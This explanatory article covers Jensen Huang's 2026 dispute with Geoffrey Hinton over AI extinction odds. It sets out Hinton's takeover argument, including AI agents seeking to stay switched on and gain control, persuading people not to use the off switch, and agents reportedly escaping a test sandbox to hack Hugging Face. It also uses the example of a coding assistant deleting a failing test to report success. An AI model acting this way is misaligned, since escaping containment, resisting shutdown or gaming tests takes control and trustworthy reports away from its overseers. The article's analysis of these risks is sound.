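# Jensen Huang's criticism of Geoffrey Hinton's AI extinction warnings

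## What Huang said about Hinton, and when

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI. Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make that AI possible. In September 2026 Huang said on a New York Times podcast that Hinton's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, usually 10 to 20 per cent, has no basis in science. He added that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong and that such predictions hurt people. Hinton answered him in October. At the time, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, describes Huang as the leading opponent of warnings like Hinton's.

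### The people and the terms

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since. The company started out making graphics chips for video games, which turned out to suit the calculations used in modern AI. By September 2026 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, so Huang has a large audience when he talks about AI and a large stake in how fast the industry grows.

Hinton has worked since the 1970s on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used two Nvidia graphics cards to train a network to recognise images. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks as a result, which contributed to the growth of Nvidia, Huang's company. Hinton joined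 Google in 2013 and left in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks.

Ezra Klein, who asked Huang about Hinton's estimate, is a New York Times columnist. His podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, is mostly long interviews about politics and policy.

Some terms come up throughout the dispute:

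- *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The collapse of society is a different event, since many people could live through it, and so is a lasting loss of human control over AI systems.
- *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, by acceptable means. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test in order to report success has an alignment problem, even though it did what its instructions literally asked.
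- *Containment* means isolating an AI system under test so that it cannot affect anything outside the test. Engineers usually do this with a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with little or no access to the internet.
- A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nvidia supplies these companies but is not usually counted among them.

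### The interview of 23 September

Klein interviewed Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and the New York Times published the episode on Wednesday 23 September 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that much of the conversation was about AI agents from OpenAI that had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Klein also asked Huang about Hinton's estimate.

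Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, a report for the news site Axios, quotes the answer at greatest length. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, adding that it was not grounded on research either. He went on, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He also called such predictions "hurtful". Dina quotes a more personal line from the same exchange: "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that." Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes Huang on Hinton's record: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions."

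That last remark is the most sweeping thing Huang said about Hinton. Constantin's article appeared more than three weeks after the episode, but the remark does come from the September interview. A Korean report of 24 September, NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026), carries it in translation.

In the episode, Huang also criticized people who warn of AI catastrophe in general. He told listeners not to assume that being "an alarmist" does society any good, and he said of AI "doomers", "Their track record is horrible." In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, a short Semafor item, Ruberry (2026) reports that Huang called fears of an existential threat a "distraction". Hinton is presumably one of the people Huang had in mind, but the claim about him and the claim about the whole group need different evidence, because his record could be better or worse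 than the group's.

The reports also disagree about which estimate Klein raised. Scribner describes it as a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Dina as a 10 per cent chance of "societal destruction". Constantin gives Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 per cent for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. Society may collapse and still leave billions of people alive, so these are separate forecasts, and a person could reasonably give them very different odds. Huang's complaint that no science supports the number could apply to any of the three versions. But the familiar summary, in which Huang rejects Hinton's odds of extinction, seems to simplify the conversation a little.

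Huang told Klein that the Hugging Face incident revealed two engineering problems. One was containment, because the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant setting limits on how software may pursue a goal. He said that labs should not ship products that are not ready, and that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If the labs say they cannot contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down".

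Klein pressed Huang on whether the labs could police themselves. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter arguing that competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. He said it was new to him that chief executives would want to be excused from antitrust and product liability law in order to slow down. He agreed with some of the letter's requests, including safety auditors from outside the companies. He also wanted more effort to go into verification, which means checking before release that a product does what it should and nothing harmful. He said Nvidia spends about 80 per cent of its effort on verification and 20 per cent on design, while most labs spend 80 per cent on making their models more capable. He expects the labs' balance to reverse.

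TechRadar's opinion column *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview* (2026) describes Huang as favouring rapid development with little or no regulation. He does want speed, and he doubts that new laws are necessary. But this description omits that he named a condition under which he would close the frontier labs, which is more than most of their critics in government have asked for.

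### Why some accounts say October

Huang's remarks date from September 2026, and Axios and The Next Web both reported the episode on the day it came out. Some accounts place the remarks in October, about three weeks too late. Judging from the coverage, the error probably comes from Hinton's reply. The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on 13 October in which he answered Huang, saying that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. Articles about the reply repeated Huang's remarks, so a reader could take the whole exchange for that week's news. Constantin, writing on 16 October, quotes the two men a few lines apart, although she dates Huang's remarks to September.

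A second source of confusion is an interview on the same subject that Huang gave CBS News only days before the Klein episode. CBS released an excerpt by Friday 18 September and broadcast the full interview on Sunday 20 September. Several phrases now associated with the quarrel with Hinton, including "0% chance" and "doomsday narratives", come from the CBS interview, in which Huang was criticizing the heads of AI companies.

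### What Huang had said before

For more than a year, Huang's main opponent on AI danger had been Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In June 2025, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, a questioner raised Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He claimed Amodei thought AI was so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said companies should develop AI openly, not "in a dark room".

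Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. On the Big Technology podcast of 30 July 2025, Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). An Nvidia spokesperson then accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors, in this case developers who release their models for anyone to use. The argument in 2025 was mostly about jobs and who gets to build AI, and hardly touched on the odds of catastrophe.

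Huang addressed predictions of AI doom directly in January 2026, on the technology podcast No Priors. His tone was still fairly mild. According to the technology site TechSpot, he conceded that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either the people who expect AI to benefit society or those who expect it to do great damage. But he also complained of "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative", and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* quotes him calling the effect "extremely hurtful". He said such stories don't help the public, the industry or governments. According to Çelebi (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives*, he also argued that pessimism discourages investment in AI safety, though most of the people he was criticising want more of that investment.

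By the end of April, Huang was harsher about the people issuing these warnings and more specific about the harm they could do. In an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, he granted that those who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of how this could backfire, in which warnings persuade college graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needs more engineers than ever. He called it "ridiculous" to scare people into thinking that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said chief executives who make such predictions have acquired a "God complex". In July he told Axios that the idea that AI will end humanity was "complete nonsense" and that policymakers should not let science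 fiction drive policy.

In September, Huang argued at a G20 event that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm." At a Goldman Sachs conference, he suggested that some of the alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem."

The alarm grew anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX then endorsed. Two days later, as technology shares fell, President Trump telephoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and called the danger from AI a hoax.

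Reports differ on how far Huang agreed with Trump. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huang agreed and said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, found Huang's tone more nuanced than Trump's. Both accounts can be right, because Huang said different things on the call and off it. Off the call, he praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that AI companies ought to pace themselves, or even pause, "if they feel that their company is out of control". But he also said that predictions that AI could end the world were "not grounded in science", almost the same words he used about Hinton nine days later.

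### What was new in September

In the CBS interview, Huang said that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the industry's public warnings irresponsible and said that the people behind them must have "ulterior reasons", though he did not know what those were. He suspected that the companies asking for a slowdown were really asking to be "relieved of the laws we do have" rather than for more laws.

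Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, took the CBS excerpt as a hardening of Huang's position. The headline has the month wrong. Huang made the remark about pacing at the All-In Summit on 14 September, so the two statements are only four days apart. Dina's reading seems right about the odds of catastrophe, because "not grounded in science" criticises someone else's evidence, whereas "0%" is Huang's own forecast. It is less convincing about the speed of development, because Huang told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and by the time the Klein episode appeared he was talking about closing labs that cannot contain their experiments.

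Huang's estimate of zero applies only to the years up to 2030, while Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, in Constantin's account, is for the coming decades. A person could consistently accept both figures.

In an earlier interview, summarised by the investor site Futunn, Huang had already brought up Hinton's forecast that the world would soon need no radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He used the same forecast against Hinton with Klein. He had also called the warnings hurtful before. Unlike in these earlier appearances, he now said that a particular scientist's probability had nothing behind it. He needed a different argument against Hinton than against Amodei and Altman, whose commercial motives he could point to because both run companies that might gain from rules that slow their rivals. Hinton runs no AI company and left Google before he began his public warnings in earnest, so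 Huang criticised the science and Hinton's record instead.

### Four separate claims

Together, the interviews contain four claims that people tend to conflate. They need to be assessed separately because the evidence for each differs in kind, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Hinton's number is unscientific. Huang means that neither science nor research supports the 10 per cent. Whether he is right depends on what sort of number it is and how Hinton arrived at it. If he is right, it follows that nobody should lean on the figure, but not that the danger is small, and his own 0 per cent needs support just as much.
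2. Hinton has a bad record as a forecaster. In its literal form, that *all* of his predictions have been wrong, the claim fails if Hinton has made one correct prediction. There is a more careful version, that his forecasts about the effects of AI have been poor enough to discount the next one, and this is the version worth testing.
3. AI safety is an engineering problem. Huang thinks that companies can make AI safe with containment, alignment work and far more verification, and that existing law can punish those who ship unsafe products. The disagreement with Hinton is over whether these methods will keep working on systems more capable than the people testing them.
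4. The warnings do harm. Huang told Klein that they could scare young people away from college by making them think AI will take the jobs they would train for. He has also said that they hurt the industry and that they discourage investment in safety. These are claims about how people respond to a warning, and they could hold even if the warning is correct.

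## Why Hinton thinks AI could take over

Huang criticised Hinton's number. Hinton also has an argument about how AI could take control away from people, and it could be sound even if the number is worthless. He has given it in pieces, mostly in lectures and interviews from 2025 and 2026. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. Identical copies of a digital system can pool what they learn. Brains cannot.
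3. An AI agent with almost any goal does better if it stays in operation and gains more control, so a clever enough agent will try to do both.
4. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.
5. If AI takes over, people get no second attempt.

If all five hold, people could lose control of AI. For everyone to die, an AI in control would also need a reason to get rid of people and a way to do it. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton suggested that AIs may have no use for people once something else keeps the power stations running.

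### Will AI become more intelligent than people?

Hinton calls this premise a guess. He told a conference in New York in May 2026 that he expects AI to outdo the best mathematicians within ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He thinks it could match Einstein in about twenty.

His reason is that AI can increasingly generate its own training material. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by imitating expert moves and became far stronger once it learned from games against itself. In mathematics, a system can propose a conjecture, test it and learn from the failures. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with their own beliefs. If a model reaches a conclusion by reasoning and it contradicts another of its beliefs, at least one of its beliefs is wrong, and the model can learn from the contradiction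 without new data.

That last step is weaker than the others. The rules of Go settle who won, and a proof is either valid or not, but a contradiction doesn't show which of the two beliefs is false. A model could make its beliefs perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the world.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has a broader objection. Nicholas Thompson, who spoke to LeCun the day before conducting the July 2025 interview, said LeCun thinks AI as currently built cannot become very powerful because it has no model of the world, learns mostly from text and cannot plan. Thompson also raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down as logic puzzles got harder.

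Hinton replied that AI was improving on every point LeCun had listed. He compared the models attempting the puzzles to a young person who solves easy problems, struggles with harder ones and gives up on the hardest. He argued that we would say this person isn't very good at reasoning, not that they can't reason at all.

Hinton has the stronger argument in this exchange. The weaknesses of AI in 2025 are poor evidence about AI in 2035, and results in mathematics have supported him so far. On the day of his New York talk, an AI proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. LeCun could still be right that text alone won't be enough, but this would affect Hinton's timing more than his conclusion, since developers can train AI on other kinds of data.

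### How digital copies pool what they learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. The full set of these results is called the gradient. Developers can load the same network onto thousands of machines and give each copy different data. Each copy computes its own gradient, the machines average the results, and every copy makes the same change:

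$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

Here *w* is the weights, *K* the number of copies, *g<sub>k</sub>* the gradient from copy *k*, and *η* the step size. If three copies compute changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 to one weight, all three apply the average, +0.1. They remain identical, so they can repeat the process with new data, and each copy benefits from data that only the others processed.

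This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's. Hinton (2023) wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, an early statement of the argument, that what a brain has learned dies with it. A person can pass knowledge on only by getting someone to imitate what they say and do, which Hinton called "slow and painful". A digital network can outlast its hardware if someone has saved the weights.

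Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. When copies of a network with a trillion weights average their changes, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits, as he explains in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. That is roughly as much information as ten billion sentences carry. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, 16 hours a day, would need about 2,400 years to say that many.

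The true gap is smaller, because most of those bits are not knowledge. The copies' gradients are noisy and overlap a lot, and engineers can often compress them heavily with little loss. But even if 99.9 per cent of the bits are redundant, one round still carries as much information as ten million sentences, or more than two years of talking, and training takes many rounds. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton says digital systems share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people, which is closer to the reduced figure than to the raw one.

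Digital systems' advantage in learning is less clear than their advantage in sharing knowledge. In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held far more knowledge than any person. He inferred that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But chatbots are trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as much language, so by this measure people learn more from each sentence.

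A second objection is that the pooling happens during training, in data centres that the developer runs. Once a model is on sale, its weights usually stay fixed, and the copies talking to customers do not merge what they learn. So far, the advantage belongs to the developer, who can stop using it but may not want to. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of Huang's interview with Klein, reports Huang as saying that agents already save the methods that worked for them, that these records can help train the next model, and that the cycle is speeding up. Huang concluded that companies need a proper release process.

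### Survival and control as subgoals

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. To do this, it has to set itself subgoals. Hinton's usual example is a journey from Europe to North America, which requires getting to an airport first. Gaining control and staying switched on are subgoals that help with nearly every task, because more control makes most tasks easier and an agent cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that "any kind of agentic AI will try to stay alive", as Fortune (2025) reported. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps.

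Huang thinks people who talk this way mistake software for a creature. In July 2026 he said people should treat agents as tools, not humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). He told Klein much the same in September. In 冷眸's account, he described an agent as software that makes a plan and optimises towards an objective someone has given it. He objected when Klein called such systems relentless, arguing that persistence takes willpower and a computer has only electrical power. He added that engineers have talked about "spawning" and "killing" processes for decades without thinking the processes were alive.

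The premise doesn't require willpower, though the warning about vocabulary is fair, since Hinton does talk about what AIs "want." A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it usually means losing the game. Hinton made a similar point when he corrected his own statement that AIs would get a self-preservation instinct: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out ..."

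Huang accepts part of the mechanism. He told Klein that an agent with an incomplete objective will naturally take the most direct route to it. His solution is alignment, by which he means putting some routes off limits.

Hinton and Huang disagree about whether developers can prohibit an AI from doing something and be sure that the prohibition worked. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton compares people's control over a neural network to their control over a child. With ordinary software, a programmer can change the behaviour by changing a few lines of code. With a neural network, programmers write the code that does the learning, but the behaviour comes from the data. The network therefore has to learn a prohibition, and it may learn a slightly different one from the one its developers had in mind. Huang's description of AI as code and numbers is accurate,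 but it doesn't rule out this kind of error.

According to Thompson, LeCun thinks badly misaligned AI is unlikely because developers would have to build bad intentions into it. Hinton answers that an agent can arrive at a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal, without anyone designing it to.

But LeCun has also proposed a way to keep AI under control, which this answer doesn't address. In a 2022 paper he described an AI that would choose its actions by predicting their results and minimising a cost function. Designers would hard-wire part of that function so that learning could not alter it. LeCun argues that they could use this part to build in obedience and safety limits, keeping the system subordinate however capable it became. In his view, the system would never choose seizing control as a subgoal, because doing so would break those limits.

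If this worked, the third premise would fail for systems of that kind. But designers would have to write a cost function that recognises disobedience or harm in every situation the system might meet, including ones they never imagined. The frontier labs have also built their products around large language models, which work differently. LeCun therefore gives much more reason to think that a takeover is avoidable than to think that the labs are avoiding it.

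Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, agrees that AI agents are dangerous and proposes an alternative. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals to pursue in it, and that people could use to monitor agents. Hinton has some sympathy for this idea. According to a CEOInterviews summary of one of his interviews, he is slightly more optimistic than he was a year or two earlier about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. His third premise doesn't apply to an oracle, at least until someone connects it to tools, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do.

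### Can people control something more intelligent?

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay about one of his podcast interviews, describes Hinton challenging people to name a single case of a dumber thing controlling a smarter one. He gives one example himself, a baby controlling its mother.

When the hosts of One Decision asked whether people could turn the AI off, Hinton called it a sensible question and gave two reasons why that might not work. An AI much more intelligent than people could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch not to use it. He thinks AIs are already about as persuasive as a person. The AI might also interfere with the switch, especially if by then it was allocating work to the data centres. According to Egan in *Godfather of AI*, after AI agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, Hinton predicted that smarter systems would have "more and more ability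 to escape control". How much the escape itself proves depends on what the agents did.

There are more counterexamples than Hinton allows. Patients hire surgeons who know far more than they do, ministers direct scientists, and anyone can close a chess program that would easily beat them. He could answer that none of these is much like people controlling an AI far more intelligent than they are. The surgeon is not vastly more intelligent than the patient, and other equally clever people can punish malpractice, while the chess program can only play chess.

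But Hinton's own generalisation has the same weakness, because it comes from animals and people, whom evolution shaped to compete with each other. No animal has ever built a more intelligent one and chosen what to teach it, so the pattern gives little guidance about AI. The two problems with the switch are better evidence because they show how control could fail.

### No second attempt

Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." This is almost true by definition, since a takeover that people could easily reverse would hardly count as one. The lack of a second chance matters because engineers normally learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers make the next design safer.

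Huang told Klein that after an incident like the escape, the labs should find the root cause, fix it and improve their procedures. He also promised that Nvidia would shut itself down if it ever lost control of its own technology.

The approach is reasonable if small failures come before large ones, and the escape is some evidence that they do. Developers don't have to get everything right first time if they can practise on weaker systems. But practice helps only to the extent that stronger systems fail in similar ways. A system that is good at persuasion, or that can tell when someone is testing it, could fail in ways its predecessors never did. A promise to shut down is also useful only while the people who made it can still keep it.

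### The weakest step

Most of the argument is empirical. The forecast that AI will surpass people is plausible, although nobody knows when it will happen. Pooling gradients is established engineering. The claim that staying on and gaining control are useful for almost any goal is conceptual, and it holds best for open-ended goals. An agent that has to book one flight within a budget, for example, gains very little from additional control.

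The weakest step comes next, when Hinton infers that an agent will do something because it would be useful to the agent. People often pass up chances to gain power, because they have other values or because it doesn't occur to them. An AI might do the same if its training gave it the right dispositions. Whether training does this reliably in systems more capable than any that exist is an empirical question, which reasoning about goals can't settle.

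Hinton can call the risk serious without settling this question. He claims only that a takeover could happen, and nobody knows how to rule that out. To show that the risk is negligible, Huang has to do more than call such systems software. He needs evidence that training or containment will work on them.

### The maternal instinct proposal

Hinton's remedy targets this same step. When he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he was still asking "how will we keep control?" and said he had no simple recipe, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). By the following summer he had largely given up on control. He told One Decision that any AI smarter than people would be able to wipe them out, so the task was to make sure it didn't want to. He compared this to keeping a tiger cub, which is safe only if you can be certain it won't want to kill you when it grows up.

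In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A mother is far more capable than her baby but looks after it because she cares about it. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He also wants the most powerful AIs to be benevolent, so that they can control any malicious AIs that other people build.

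He admits that nobody knows how to do this. He thinks choosing better training data would help, and notes that current chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. He mainly asks for more research, preferably in international institutes, since no country wants AI to take over. He doubts companies will do enough by themselves. In his New York talk, he compared their race to the competition between bands of chimpanzees that made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He said he expected the race to produce AIs that "aren't nice".

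Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, rejected Hinton's framing in that talk. He wrote that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that learns to predict the language of real beings, not creating beings. Lichtenberg concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. That seems mistaken, because none of the five premises requires AI to be conscious. An agent that plans well enough to disable its off switch is dangerous whether or not it experiences anything. Marcus's point is a stronger objection to the remedy, because if a model learns to write as a caring person would, its developers may struggle to tell whether it will still act that way when it has power over them.

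LeCun said in August 2025 that Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts was a simplified version of what he himself had advocated for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails he would build in. Despite their public disagreement, both men want AI to have built-in drives that protect people. But LeCun's AI would obey people, while Hinton's might overrule them, as a loving mother overrules a child who can't dismiss her when she thinks she knows better. Hinton's proposal might keep people safe, but it would leave them with little say over a system that disagreed with them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference as Hinton, called maternal instincts the wrong way to frame the problem and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

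## Where the 10 to 20 per cent figure comes from

Hinton's figure is a gut feeling, as he has said several times, and doesn't come from a model or data. He has used it for two different events, human extinction and AI taking control, and over periods ranging from about ten years to no stated limit.

### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton gave no number at first. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable". By December, Kevin Roose of the New York Times was reporting Hinton's estimate as 10 per cent, and Hinton has given several versions of the figure since.

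| When | Figure | Event | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 10% | Extinction, if governments don't regulate AI strongly | 30 years |
| May 2024 | 50% | People having to confront an AI that tries to take over | 5 to 20 years ahead |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given |
| July 2025 | 20% | AI kills everyone | 20 years |
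| December 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | "Eventually" |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills everyone | About 10 years |

The May 2024 figure is much higher because it covers an attempted takeover, which people might defeat. Hinton also said that year that his own impression of the existential risk was above 50 per cent, but that he gave a lower number because other people thought the risk was lower. The 10 to 20 per cent is therefore a compromise between his judgement and theirs. Averaging is a sensible way to treat a guess, but it means that Hinton's figure and his colleagues' figures don't independently support each other.

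Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports the April 2025 version of the estimate, from another CBS interview. Hinton called it a "wild guess" and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. But he said the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1 per cent and below 99, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". LeCun, another prominent expert, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 per cent.

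The event that the figure refers to can change within a few sentences, as it did in the July 2025 interview. Nicholas Thompson asked about a 20 per cent chance of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" in the next 20 years, and Hinton agreed, "more or less". Thompson then used Hinton's image of the tiger cub to ask whether he meant a 20 per cent chance that the cub devours everyone or a certainty that it devours 20 per cent of people. Hinton said he meant everyone. In Digital Watch's transcript, he describes all such numbers as "just gut feelings".

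Hinton talked about AI takeover again in an interview on CNN's State of the Union, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*, sozai.app's summary and transcript of the interview. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) dates the interview to 28 December.

On 12 August 2026 the CNN presenter Phil Mattingly quoted Hinton's figure back to him as the chance that AI "will wipe out humanity". Hinton replied that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper*, 2026). He said there was no good evidence for an estimate because people have never dealt with anything like this before. He added that the idea behind his maternal instinct proposal had made him a little less scared over the past year.

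Hinton's estimate had hardly changed four weeks later. On the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September, he said that 10 per cent seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, that 1 per cent would be silly, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese account based on a Business Insider report, includes these remarks. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, was surprised that he broadly agreed with an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. 凤凰网 identifies the researcher as Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, but Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which quotes the BBC directly, names Evan Hubinger and is probably correct.

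Hinton said on Newsnight that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, so it is hard to see how he can also rule out 1 per cent.

He also said that the likely time until a disaster had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 years, and now to perhaps ten or less. It is odd, then, that his headline figure has stayed the same. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year, while over ten years it is about 1.05 per cent, so the implied yearly risk has tripled since 2023. Hinton probably never tied the figure closely to a date.

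Klein put the estimate to Huang two weeks after Newsnight, and the 10 per cent in Huang's answer matches what Hinton had said there. According to Scribner, Klein's question was about societal collapse, but none of the statements above mention that. Scribner links the estimate to the August CNN interview, in which Mattingly spoke of wiping out humanity. A single NewsTomato article includes both versions. It says Huang attacked the claim that the chance of societal collapse is about 10 per cent, and that Hinton has repeatedly put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. The reference to societal collapse probably came from Klein's wording or a reporter's paraphrase of it.

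### Hinton's reply to Huang

Hinton told the Guardian in October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. Constantin reports that he compared it to a bus nobody would board after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In a later interview, he answered the charge of irresponsibility by saying that the irresponsible researcher is one who believes AI threatens human survival and stays silent, according to 21世纪经济报道's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report of 30 November.

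The reply is partly right, because someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe thinks it will probably not happen. But a probability is still a forecast, and Huang can fairly ask what supports it.

### How to put a number on something that has never happened

A subjective probability is a measure of how strongly someone believes an event will happen. It has a precise meaning, even though it is not a measured frequency. Suppose you can bet either on the event or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, for the same prize. If you have no preference between the two bets, your probability for the event is 10 per cent. This definition also applies to events that have never happened before.

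Engineers and scientists use such numbers when they have no past cases to count. In 1975, before any large commercial reactor had melted down, a team led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a meltdown at American nuclear plants. They listed the sequences of failures that could lead to one and multiplied the chances of the failures in each sequence, which gave about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and at least five have melted down. The comparison is crude, because the reactors differ in design, but it suggests that the estimate was several times too low. Rasmussen's team knew how often many of the pumps and valves failed, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

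People who estimate the risk from AI rely on experts' opinions, on forecasting tournaments and on breaking the event into steps.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey to ask about extinction is by AI Impacts, a research group in California. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 per cent of those they contacted responded. Randomly chosen groups received different versions of the questions. The results appeared in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

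The median answer was 5 per cent for the chance that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to about 16 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton's figure is therefore above the typical answer but not unusual among AI researchers.

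There is reason to doubt these answers. The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, the same two events that Hinton moves between. Another group answered a narrower question, about such an outcome happening because people cannot control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice that of the first group. The two medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. The narrower wording probably made a disaster easier to imagine.

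The researchers were also inconsistent about timing. Their middle estimate for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but their middle estimate for automating every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

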